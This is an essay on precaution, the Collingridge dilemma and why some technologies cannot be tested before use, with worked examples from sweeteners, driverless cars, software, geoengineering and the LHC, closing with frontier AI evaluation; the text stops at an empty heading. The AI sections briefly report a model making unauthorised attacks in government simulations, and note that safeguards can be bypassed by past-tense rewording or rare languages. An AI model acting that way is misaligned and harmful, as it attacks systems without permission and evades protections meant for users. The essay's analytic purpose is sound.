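# Precaution, the Collingridge dilemma and technologies that cannot be tested before deployment

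## Deciding before the evidence is complete

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective action against a serious threat before scientists have established that the threat is real. The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British historian of science David Collingridge, is that people at first know too little about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, and by the time they know enough, control has become slow and expensive.

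The precautionary principle and the Collingridge dilemma date from the 1970s and 1980s, when governments were arguing over pollution, chemicals and nuclear power. Precaution has since entered the law. At the 1992 Rio conference, governments declared that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The European Union's treaty bases environmental policy on the principle, and France wrote it into its constitution in 2005, as the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* records. Collingridge's dilemma has stayed mostly in the scholarly literature, where *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes it as "a perennial reference point". Both ideas apply to technologies whose worst effects show only in use, because officials have no proof of either harm or safety when acting would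 be easiest.

### An invented case

A company asks a regulator for permission to sell a new sweetener. It has given the sweetener to 3,000 volunteers for a year, and none fell ill from it. Two laboratories have fed it to rats and found slight kidney damage, of a kind that might lead to kidney failure in people after about ten years.

Suppose the suspicion is right, and the sweetener will eventually destroy the kidneys of one regular user in 10,000. Even if all 3,000 volunteers had gone on eating it for ten years, the expected number of cases among them would be 0.3, so the trial would most likely have found none whether or not the sweetener was harmful. If 20 million people eat it regularly, the expected number is 2,000. By then bakeries will have changed their recipes and the company will have built its factories, and both will have reasons to resist a ban.

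A regulator who asks for more research on a sweetener is still making a decision, because the sweetener is either on sale or off sale while she waits. Courts are in a similar position. Ross points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that a judge cannot end a trial with a "maybe", because the accused has to go to prison or go home.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In the literature on precaution, "risk" refers to cases where people know the possible outcomes and how probable each one is. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers almost any chance of something bad. A motor insurer, for example, faces risk in the narrower sense because it doesn't know which customers will crash this year but can estimate how many will from decades of claims.

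People face uncertainty when they can name the possible outcomes but have no reliable probabilities for them. A couple buying a house beside the route of a planned road know that the road may bring noise and lower the house's price, but they have no sound basis for estimating how likely either is.

Under ignorance, some of the possible outcomes are also missing from the list. Someone using a spray deodorant in 1970 might have worried about getting it in her eyes, but she could not have known to worry about the ozone layer. Scientists did not propose a mechanism by which chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans, could destroy ozone until 1974.

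*Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* traces the distinction between risk and uncertainty to Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), in which risk is measurable and uncertainty is not. Ignorance became a separate category much later. In *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding the PP*, Wynne (2019) dates the fuller set of distinctions to his own work of 1992 and Andy Stirling's elaboration of it in 1997. He complains that scientists who advise governments still leave out most of these distinctions, and he describes ignorance as a state in which people do not even know which questions to ask.

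One substance can fall under more than one of these headings at once. The European Environment Agency treats asbestos as a known risk from 1930 onwards, yet it lists mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, as a complete surprise until 1959. An official who had studied the dust carefully in the 1940s would have been right about the hazard she knew but unaware that asbestos also caused mesothelioma. Similarly, the sweetener's kidney damage is a matter of uncertainty, because the regulator can name it but does not have the figure of one in 10,000, which only the inventor of the story knows. Any other effects the sweetener might have on people over thirty years are a matter of ignorance.

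Ignorance is seldom total, though. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which draws conclusions from a century of late responses to hazards, notes that chemists knew from the outset that CFCs were new to nature, lasted a long time and would spread everywhere. Nobody could have predicted an ozone hole from those facts, but they implied that any harm would take many years to go away. *Twelve late lessons* also distinguishes "societal ignorance", where nobody has the knowledge, from "institutional ignorance", where somebody has it but the people deciding do not. If a company kept a rat study unpublished in its files, the regulator's ignorance would be institutional, and a duty to disclose would fix it. Such a duty would not have helped with CFCs in 1970, because nobody yet knew that they damaged the ozone layer.

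### Who must prove, and how strongly

The burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. English-speaking legal systems require proof beyond reasonable doubt for crimes, but in most civil disputes a claim only has to be more likely true than not. The same evidence can therefore meet the civil standard but not the criminal one. Ross gives the example of defendants whom a criminal court acquits of sexual assault and a civil court then holds liable for it.

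Suppose the regulator's advisers, after reading all the available evidence, estimate a 30 percent chance that the sweetener damages kidneys. Under uncertainty, such a figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it makes the reasoning easier to follow.

| Who must prove what | Standard | Strength of the evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator must show harm | 20 percent | 30 percent | No sale |
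| The regulator must show harm | 90 percent | 30 percent | Sale |
| The company must show safety | More than 50 percent | 70 percent | Sale |
| The company must show safety | 90 percent | 70 percent | No sale |

With the same evidence about kidneys and a 90 percent standard of proof, the product can be sold if the burden is on the regulator but not if it is on the company. If the burden stays on the company and the standard drops to "more likely than not", the product can be sold again.

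The burden of proof matters most when the standard of proof is high, because neither side can then meet the standard and whichever side has the burden loses. Under a "more likely than not" standard, shifting the burden would change nothing in this case, because the probability of harm is 30 percent, so the regulator could not show harm and the company could show safety. Each rule will sometimes keep a harmless sweetener off the market (a false alarm) or let a harmful one on (a missed alarm). With the same evidence, changing the standard makes one of these mistakes rarer only by making the other more common.

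Legislators can set different standards of proof for regulators and manufacturers. Under Sweden's chemicals law of 1973, regulators could act against a substance on a "scientific suspicion of risk", while a manufacturer who wanted to clear a suspect substance had to show beyond reasonable doubt that it was safe. The European Environment Agency illustrates these standards as 10 to 33 percent for regulators and 90 to 99 percent for manufacturers. With any thresholds close to these, the sweetener would stay off the Swedish market.

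Much of the argument about precaution has concerned only who bears the burden of proof. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, for instance, defends a version that shifts the burden of proof on safety. Supporters of such a shift do not always say how much proof is enough. Van den Belt, discussing genetically modified crops in *Biotechnology, the US-EU dispute and the Precautionary Principle*, argued that moving the burden to a technology's proponents makes sense only if somebody also specifies the standard of proof. Without a standard, regulators and campaigners can keep asking for more assurances, and the company cannot know when it has done enough.

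### Diffuse threats and sudden catastrophes

The sweetener is a diffuse threat, one whose harm is spread over so many people, causes or years that no single event or victim reveals it. Kidneys fail for other reasons, chiefly diabetes and high blood pressure. If 10,000 of the 20 million users would have developed kidney failure every year anyway, and the 2,000 extra cases arrive evenly over a decade, the yearly count rises from 10,000 to 10,200. An ageing population or a better blood test could also produce a 2 percent rise, and statisticians would need years of records to rule out such explanations.

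The visibility of a harm has little to do with its size. According to the European Environment Agency, regulators acted quickly on the hormone drug DES, the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP after only four to seven cases. The victims of the first two had cancers so rare that even a handful of cases stood out. Smoking multiplies the rate of heart disease by only about one and a half, but heart disease is so common that this increase causes a great many deaths. Air pollution similarly causes many deaths by modestly raising the rates of common diseases. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that coal-fired power stations caused 13,200 deaths from respiratory illness in the United States in 2010.

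Diffuse harm leaves evidence, but someone has to collect it. British officials defended their early policy on "mad cow disease" partly by arguing that cows did not pass it to their calves. Veterinary scientists had identified the disease in 1986, but research on whether cows passed it to their calves began only in 1989, and eventually showed that they did. The European Environment Agency considers this a classic case of confusing "no evidence of harm" with "evidence of no harm".

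A sudden catastrophe raises a different difficulty, because the record may be clean until the day it happens. Most people who work in nuclear power stations, and most of the organisations that run them, will never experience a severe accident. They learn something from smaller failures, but engineers have to estimate the chance of a meltdown largely from models. The STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* compares a modelled figure of one in 1,000,000 with a historical record of more than one meltdown with a radioactive release per 4,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). That count includes Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. Counting the Fukushima meltdowns as one accident, since a single earthquake and tsunami struck all three reactors, halves the observed rate but still leaves it more than a hundred times the modelled one. The chance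 of a meltdown had looked like a risk with a precise probability, but it was closer to uncertainty.

A technology with a short record can still be controlled. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts nuclear power and civil aviation among the successes of the past decades, because engineers could build in several layers of protection and the organisations running the plants and aircraft were few and competent. In both industries, people knew fairly well what kind of accident they were guarding against.

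Some events are both catastrophes and diffuse threats. About 35 people died of injuries and acute radiation soon after Chernobyl. Another 4,000 or so, among roughly five million people with lower exposures, are projected to die early from cancer. That is fewer than one in a thousand, and doctors could not identify which patients they are. A regulator who waits on a diffuse threat gains evidence while people are being harmed, whereas one who waits on a possible catastrophe may get no evidence until the damage happens.

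### Frontier AI, testing and deployment

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, classes them as the most capable foundation models. Foundation models take very large amounts of data and computing power to build and serve many different applications. The report's examples from March 2025 include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models soon overtook.

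Testing a model means giving it tasks under conditions the tester chooses and recording what it does. The developer's staff do this, sometimes with outside evaluators. Release means making the model available to people outside the company. The developer may offer it as a chat product, let other firms' software call on it, or publish its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. Deployment is broader and covers any use of the model for real work, including when the company's engineers use it to write code or run experiments, which may happen well before the public release.

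The sweetener first reaches ordinary customers when it goes on sale, so it makes sense to check it before permitting its sale. But a developer may already be using an AI model on its own systems before releasing it. A rule that applies only at release doesn't cover this earlier use, and officials may not know that it has begun, which is another case of institutional ignorance.

Bommasani and colleagues write that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm, and that experts disagree about the probability. That is uncertainty in the strict sense. Ignorance is likely too, because nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with a general-purpose tool. Other technologies have raised the same difficulty, such as the X-ray machines in children's shoe shops in the 1950s. AI could also cause both the kind of harm associated with the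 sweetener and the kind associated with the reactor. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, lists both discriminatory data and the end of civilisation among the possible harms. Discrimination by a model would be diffuse, because each applicant refused a loan has other possible explanations for the refusal. A catastrophe might come without a run of smaller ones before it.

### What has to be settled

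Can the precautionary principle and the Collingridge dilemma guide action, or do they only describe the regulator's problem? Ethics Unwrapped doubts that precaution can do much for AI, because the balance of benefit and harm depends on facts nobody has yet and the principle doesn't supply them. That is true, but the regulator considering the sweetener also lacks the facts, and she will still decide her case by some rule, even if nobody has written it down.

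The regulator needs to decide who bears the burden of proof and what standard of proof would justify action. She also needs a reason for these choices that does not simply restate her hopes or fears about sweeteners.

If a regulator may act only on a replicated finding of harm in people, she will have to let the product go on sale first. A controlled replication is an independent repetition of an experiment that compares exposed and unexposed cases under fixed conditions. In medicine, policymakers have often given priority to randomised trials, which make this kind of comparison. Bommasani and colleagues think the science of AI is too immature for so narrow a rule, and they also count historical cases, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as evidence. A second team can repeat some of this work, just as a third laboratory could repeat the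 rat study, but nobody can repeat under fixed conditions what happens when 20 million people eat a sweetener for ten years.

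## Why some technologies cannot be tested before use

The American nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "trans-scientific" in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) for questions like the one about the 20 million people eating a sweetener. These are questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

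One of his examples was the effect of weak radiation on mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays (roughly 30,000 millirems) double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, about the yearly dose that standard-setters accepted for the public at the time, would raise the rate by half of one percent. To check this directly, an experimenter would need about 8 billion mice at the 95 percent confidence level, or 195 million at 60 percent.

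The numbers are so large because mutations happen by chance, so even two identical groups of mice would probably have different numbers of mutations. When an experimenter expects 10,000 mutations, the count typically varies by about 100 (the square root of 10,000), or 1 percent, which is enough to hide an increase of half a percent. She would need around 300,000 mutations in each group to detect an increase that small. Far fewer than one mouse in 1,000 has a new mutation of the kind laboratories look for, so reaching that count takes billions of mice.

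The number of mice needed falls roughly with the square of the dose. Weinberg noted that testing a dose some thirty times larger, which a woman might accumulate over her child-bearing years, would still require about 10 million mice. Experimenters therefore use high doses and extrapolate downwards, and their answer depends on the curve they assume. Weinberg mentioned indirect evidence that the effect of X-rays at low doses grows with the square of the dose. If this relationship held up to 30 roentgens, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by 0.0025 percent. That is one two-hundredth of the estimate that assumes a proportional effect, although the two curves agree at 30 roentgens.

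It may be impossible to answer a question about a technology before people use it, and cost is only one reason. Failures may be too rare to observe, effects may appear only at full scale, the test itself may create the hazard, or testers may be unable to reproduce the conditions of use. Many technologies face more than one of these obstacles.

### Failures too rare to observe

Suppose a device fails with the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n successes and no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean record had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. The limit is where

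(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This means that a device with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in 95 percent or more of such n-trial tests. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 percent probability of being below the limit.

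The sweetener company's trial of 3,000 volunteers, which found no kidney failure, therefore rules out a rate above about one user in 1,000 within a year. To rule out the true rate of one in 10,000 over ten years, the company would need to follow about 30,000 volunteers for a decade.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Human driving in the United States results in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is at least as safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated how long 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need to support this and other claims.

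| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Miles needed | Time with 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes no more often than people do (no reported crash in the test) | 1.6 million | 1 month |
| Injures no more often than people do (no reported injury in the test) | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Kills no more often than people do (no death in the test) | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
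| Death rate 20 percent lower than people's | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first three rows assume a perfect record. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The last row allows a one-in-five chance that the test misses a real improvement. Smaller improvements take more miles to detect, and cars only 5 percent safer than human drivers would have to drive 215 billion miles to show that they were safer.

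A company could cover the distances needed to test driverless cars by putting them into service, but then the public takes part in the test. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) described two possible outcomes of deploying imperfect cars. They might improve faster on the road and save more lives overall, or a crash might provoke a backlash that stops the industry.

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the distance in RAND's calculation, but Waymo reached it by carrying passengers. Before release, the company relies on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It calls its crash data "retrospective validation". It reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers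 would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which works out to about 3 crashes instead of 58. Its headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not show whether any of the crashes were fatal.

These results are good evidence about the roads where Waymo has driven. They cover little or no snow, and Quartz (2026) noted that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance, counts of severe crashes are still small, and critics want more evaluations from outside the company. The 3/n calculation also requires the car and its surroundings to stay the same, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo is now fitting the sixth generation of its driving system to a new model of car. The old miles are still relevant to the new car, but they can't simply be added to its record.

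The target for some software is far stricter than for cars. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered programs that control aircraft or reactors, for which engineers may demand a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. A program that just met this target would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. That would take 1,141,550 years on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers running in parallel.

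Engineers have tried to get round this by having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, testers can calculate how often two will fail together from failure rates high enough to measure. For example, if each version fails on one input in a million, two will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion (3p²). But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently.

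Testing whether versions fail independently is as hard as testing the whole system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A team that ran the system for 100 years would probably see no shared failure. If it concluded that the versions were independent, it would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. Butler and Finelli also extrapolated the trend in a program's failure rate as programmers removed its bugs. For one program, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

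Testers can still measure moderate failure rates and try the parts separately, and mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification. Car makers can simulate dangerous situations thousands of times, or stage them on a track, without waiting for them to happen on a road. Such tests find faults, but they give a failure rate only if the tester knows how often each situation occurs in traffic. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest".

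### Effects that appear only at full scale

Engineers usually build and run a full-size jet engine before selling any, but they cannot test a dam this way. Weinberg gave the Aswan Dam as an example. He added that such structures may last 100 years, so even if someone built a prototype, it would make little sense to wait for its weaknesses to appear before starting on the next one.

Stratospheric geoengineering is a harder case, because there is only one atmosphere. The proposal is to cool the Earth by putting particles, usually droplets formed from sulphur dioxide, into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back to space. *A Test for Geoengineering?* (Robock, Bunzl and colleagues, 2010) argues that nobody can test this in the atmosphere without implementing it at full scale.

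Part of their argument is that a small release of sulphur would show how droplets form in clean air, whereas aircraft in a working scheme would keep adding sulphur to an existing cloud. Some of that sulphur would enlarge old droplets instead of forming new ones. Bigger droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall out of the sky sooner. To learn how much sulphur a given amount of cooling requires, someone would have to add it to an existing cloud, and such a cloud spreads round the world.

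Robock and colleagues also argued that temperature and rainfall vary so much from year to year that the effects of a weak test could not be detected. They thought that only a large test lasting a decade would be enough. A test of that size could disrupt food production on a large scale, which is one of the dangers the test would be meant to assess.

In *Can we test geoengineering?* (2011), MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues disagreed. They used a climate model to simulate global tests weaker than a full deployment, and found that such tests could provide meaningful information about the climate's response within a decade. Running a test for longer can make up for using a weaker intervention.

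In a simplified calculation, halving the strength of a cooling test quadruples the time it needs. Suppose the global average temperature varies by about 0.1 °C from year to year, each year independently of the last. The average over T years then varies by about 0.1/√T °C. If the cooling must be twice that size to be detected, a cooling of 0.2 °C can be detected in one year, 0.1 °C in four years, and 0.05 °C in sixteen. A real test would take longer, because the oceans delay the cooling and warm years tend to come in runs.

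*Can we test geoengineering?* also concedes that a short test cannot reveal effects that take many decades to develop, and that changes in regional rainfall would be harder to measure than changes in global temperature. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. A test at a tenth of full strength could show whether the planet cools about as much as models predict, but it would not show a farmer in India what will happen to the monsoon after forty years. The test would also affect everyone on Earth while it lasted, so people who object to deployment may object to the test for the same reasons.

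Volcanic eruptions provide some evidence about the effects of spraying sulphur into the atmosphere. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, its sulphur cooled the world by about half a degree, and climate scientists could compare the cooling with their models. The cloud was mostly gone within two or three years, so the eruption is better evidence of a sulphur cloud's first effects than of what would happen if somebody maintained one for fifty years.

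### Tests that are themselves the hazard

Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in 2008, some critics feared that it might destroy the Earth. They thought its collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would grow, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Running the collider would test these fears, but if they were correct, the test itself would destroy the Earth.

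The laboratory's safety assessors looked for natural collisions of the same kind. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, some with more energy than the collider can produce. The Earth has survived these collisions, which the assessors estimated in 2008 were equivalent to about 100,000 runs of the collider's whole programme.

By the 3/n rule, even 100,000 runs without a disaster would not rule out a chance of disaster as high as about 1 in 33,000 per run. The record is also biased, because nobody would have survived a disaster to record it. The assessors therefore also cited the survival of the Sun and other stars, which cosmic rays have hit many more times.

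Another gap was that cosmic rays arrive fast, so anything dangerous they made would probably pass through the Earth, whereas a collider might make something slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano dealt with this in 2008 by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes of the kind a collider might make. Astronomers can see that these stars have survived for very long periods.

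Each step made the argument stronger and also more complicated. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), asked how much confidence a very small calculated risk deserves when the calculation might contain a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

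A safety report normally gives only P(X given A), the risk of catastrophe if the argument is right. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that one such argument in 1,000 is seriously flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 when the argument is flawed. The second part of the sum, the risk from a flawed argument, is then one in a million, and the total is about a thousand times the reported figure. This example is the first row of the table, whose numbers are invented.

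| Case | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| A smaller calculated risk | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| A second, independent argument | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 500 million |
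| Less danger if the argument fails | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |

Making the calculated risk a thousand times smaller barely reduces the total risk, because nearly all of the total comes from the chance of a mistake in the argument. A second argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. But physicists share textbooks and theories, so their arguments may go wrong together, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

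The method's weak point is that nobody can measure the risk if the safety argument is flawed. A bad argument for safety does not make a machine dangerous, and most physicists would put this risk far below one in 1,000. If it is low enough, the correction hardly matters, as the last row shows. The formula is still useful because anyone who uses it to claim a risk of one in a billion must also estimate the chance that they have made a mistake, and one in a billion is not a believable estimate.

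Experts have wrongly predicted what a technology would do. In 1954 American weapons designers expected their Castle Bravo bomb to release about 6 megatons. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

When a full test might itself cause the disaster, people have to rely on natural analogues and theory, and sometimes approach the dangerous conditions in stages. In 1974, molecular biologists halted some of their own recombinant DNA experiments because of a related worry. The collider has now run for years without harm, but we would expect the same record even if the risk had been one in a million.

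### Conditions of use that nobody can reproduce

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence against Soviet nuclear missiles, and the proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Its computers would have had to detect thousands of objects in flight, tell warheads from decoys, and assign weapons to the warheads within minutes. David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the US Navy, joined a panel on the project's computing in 1985 and soon resigned. He explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

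Parnas argued that nobody could have good reason to trust the program, not that it would be impossible to write. The programmers would have to guess what Soviet missiles and decoys would look like, and the enemy would try to make those guesses wrong. The battle would probably destroy some of the system's sensors and computers. Large programs normally become dependable because people use them, find faults and fix them, but a nuclear attack would be over before anyone could do that.

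Software's behavior between tested cases is also harder to predict. An engineer who loads a bridge with 10 tonnes and then with 20 can be fairly sure how it will behave at 15. A program may handle 10 targets and 20 targets correctly but crash at 15, because a small change in the input can make it follow a completely different path through the code. A large program has far too many possible paths for anyone to test them all.

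A panel advising the Pentagon answered that the designers should break the system into loosely connected battle stations, so that the military could test one and infer how the whole would perform. Parnas replied that this works only if the stations are nearly independent. The stations would need to share information to follow the same warheads, and all would face the same surprises from the enemy.

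The two sides also differed over what the system had to do. Parnas argued against a shield that a country could rely on instead of its nuclear deterrent. Some supporters wanted only a defence good enough to make an attacker uncertain of success. A partly reliable system might do that, and test interceptions would be more relevant evidence for such a system than for a shield that must work the first time.

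The Patriot, a smaller missile defence system, later failed in a way that fits Parnas's warning. The United States had designed it largely for mobile use in Europe, where each battery was expected to run only for short periods. In Saudi Arabia in February 1991, one battery ran for about 100 hours without a restart. A tiny timekeeping error grew to a third of a second, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The missile killed 28 American soldiers the day before corrected software arrived.

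Anyone could have reproduced that condition by leaving a battery switched on for four days, but the testers did not think of it because they had a different war in mind. Some conditions in missile defence, such as a full nuclear attack, cannot be tested, while others are easy to test once somebody has thought of them. Exercises, simulations and teams that play the enemy help with the second kind, and developers of AI models use such teams too. A simulation of a nuclear attack, however, includes only the enemy tactics its designers have thought of.

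### Testing a narrower claim

Weinberg separated two questions about the safety rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. Experts agreed that if all the rods in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless the reactor had other protections. They disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail at once, and no practical experiment would have settled that. It would be misleading to call the reactor testable or untestable without saying which question was at issue.

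Testing difficulty also varies greatly between systems with the same reliability target. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program receiving ten inputs a second would take more than a million years to test for a failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours. If the program received one input a month, and testers could run ten inputs a second, the expected time would fall to 16 days. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, so the second figure is optimistic, but the gap is still very large.

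Engineers can sometimes change a technology so that an unanswered question about its safety matters less. Weinberg described how American regulators had allowed people near nuclear plants an average of up to 170 millirems of radiation a year, and scientists had argued bitterly over whether this was safe. Reactor builders then found that they could keep emissions to a hundredth of that or less. Scientists still did not know what 170 millirems a year does to people, but regulators could now lower the limit, so the answer was less urgent.

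Weinberg thought that scientists' main duty in such disputes was to say where science ends, and he complained that neither side in the radiation argument had been willing to do so. The sweetener company could meet this duty by stating that its trial provides evidence about the first year of eating the sweetener but not the thirtieth.

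## What tests of frontier AI can show before release

Developers of frontier AI test their models before release, so they can also say where their evidence ends. In some ways a model is easier to test than a sweetener, because every copy is identical, a tester can run thousands of copies at once, and results don't take ten years. The claim that frontier AI cannot be tested before release is therefore too broad.

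A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into well-protected computers. If the test doesn't find the capability, the model may still have it. No test before release can establish that a model will do no harm once millions of people are using it.

### Finding a dangerous capability

To show that a model can break into a certain kind of system, a tester only has to see it succeed. OpenAI relies on such results in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The framework's highest cybersecurity level is "Critical". According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general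 goal.

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at this level in September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs a tenth as much to use, in October. OpenAI's example of a job for Terra is copying invoice details into accounting software. Most buyers will never need a model that can attack a bank, but the model they buy has that ability, so developers have to test for capabilities unrelated to a model's main uses.

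A positive result can still mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from more than 100 experts, points out that many tests use multiple-choice questions. A model can sometimes pick the right answer by a shortcut, without the skill the test is supposed to measure.

Testers also choose the test conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran GPT-6 Astra in simulations where it could attack organisations through the software they get from others. Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out such attacks without authorisation, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. This is good evidence that the model can behave this way, but a company that uses Astra for ordinary programming cannot tell from these simulations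 how often to expect it.

Some capabilities are too dangerous to test in full. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers might have to ask it to help with part of the work. In 2025 several developers added safeguards when they released new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons, although nobody had shown that the models could do so.

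### When a test finds nothing

A clean test is some evidence that a model lacks a capability. Its strength depends on how likely the test was to find the capability if the model had it. Suppose evaluators think, before testing, that there is a 30 percent chance that a model can break into a bank's network. Let d be the chance that their test reveals this ability if the model has it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that remains after the test finds nothing:

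remaining chance = 0.3 × (1 − d) / [0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.7]

The top line is the chance that the model has the ability and the test misses it. The 0.7 is the chance that the model lacks the ability, in which case the test correctly finds nothing.

| Chance that the test finds the ability if the model has it | Chance that the model has it after a clean test |
|---|---|
| 95 percent | 2 percent |
| 80 percent | 8 percent |
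| 40 percent | 20 percent |
| 0 percent | 30 percent |

When one of these tests doesn't find an ability, the result can nearly rule that ability out or provide no evidence at all, depending on how good the test is. Evaluators seldom know how good their test is. They could try it on models they know have the ability, but a new model might respond to it differently.

Tests of frontier AI probably miss some risks. Bengio and colleagues warn that a failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low. The results of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, vary with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they try and which tools the model can use. Researchers have got past models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, so a team that tried only the present tense would have missed the weakness.

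A model can also do more after a test than during it, even if its weights stay the same, because users may connect it to better tools or let it use more computing power on each answer. An evaluator who finds nothing of concern in March has tested the model only with the tools and techniques available then, and users will still have the model in December, when better ones may exist.

### From 10,000 trials to 100 million uses

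Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 requests and gets no harmful answers. By the 3/n rule, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the model answers harmfully at most about 3 times in 10,000. At that upper limit, 100 million requests would produce about 30,000 harmful answers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each person made only one request a week, the systems would together receive 100 million requests a day.

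The true number of harmful answers could be far below 30,000, or even zero. The developer could lower the limit by testing more. After 3 million requests without a harmful answer, the limit would be about 100 in 100 million. Running that many requests is much easier than driving hundreds of millions of miles, although somebody has to check the 3 million answers.

A bigger test will not reveal failures in the kinds of use it leaves out. The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use. Suppose 1 percent of real requests are in languages the testers did not try, and the model answers one in 100 of these harmfully. Then 100 million requests would produce about 10,000 harmful answers in those languages. A developer that tested a billion requests in English would see none of these failures. The worry is realistic because people can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by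 writing in a language that is rare in its training data.

Some users also look for failures on purpose. A random sample of requests may almost never include the wording that defeats a safeguard, but once one person has found it, thousands of others can copy it. The failure rate then depends on what people have learned since release. Parnas raised the same objection to testing missile defences, because the enemy would choose the conditions of the real attack.

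Other harms would not count as failures in any trial. Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of the people who use AI companion apps show growing loneliness and less contact with others. They also cite early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. A tester could read any one of these people's conversations and find nothing wrong. If the harm is real, it is diffuse, and researchers would have to follow many users over months or years to look for it.

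### The evaluation gap

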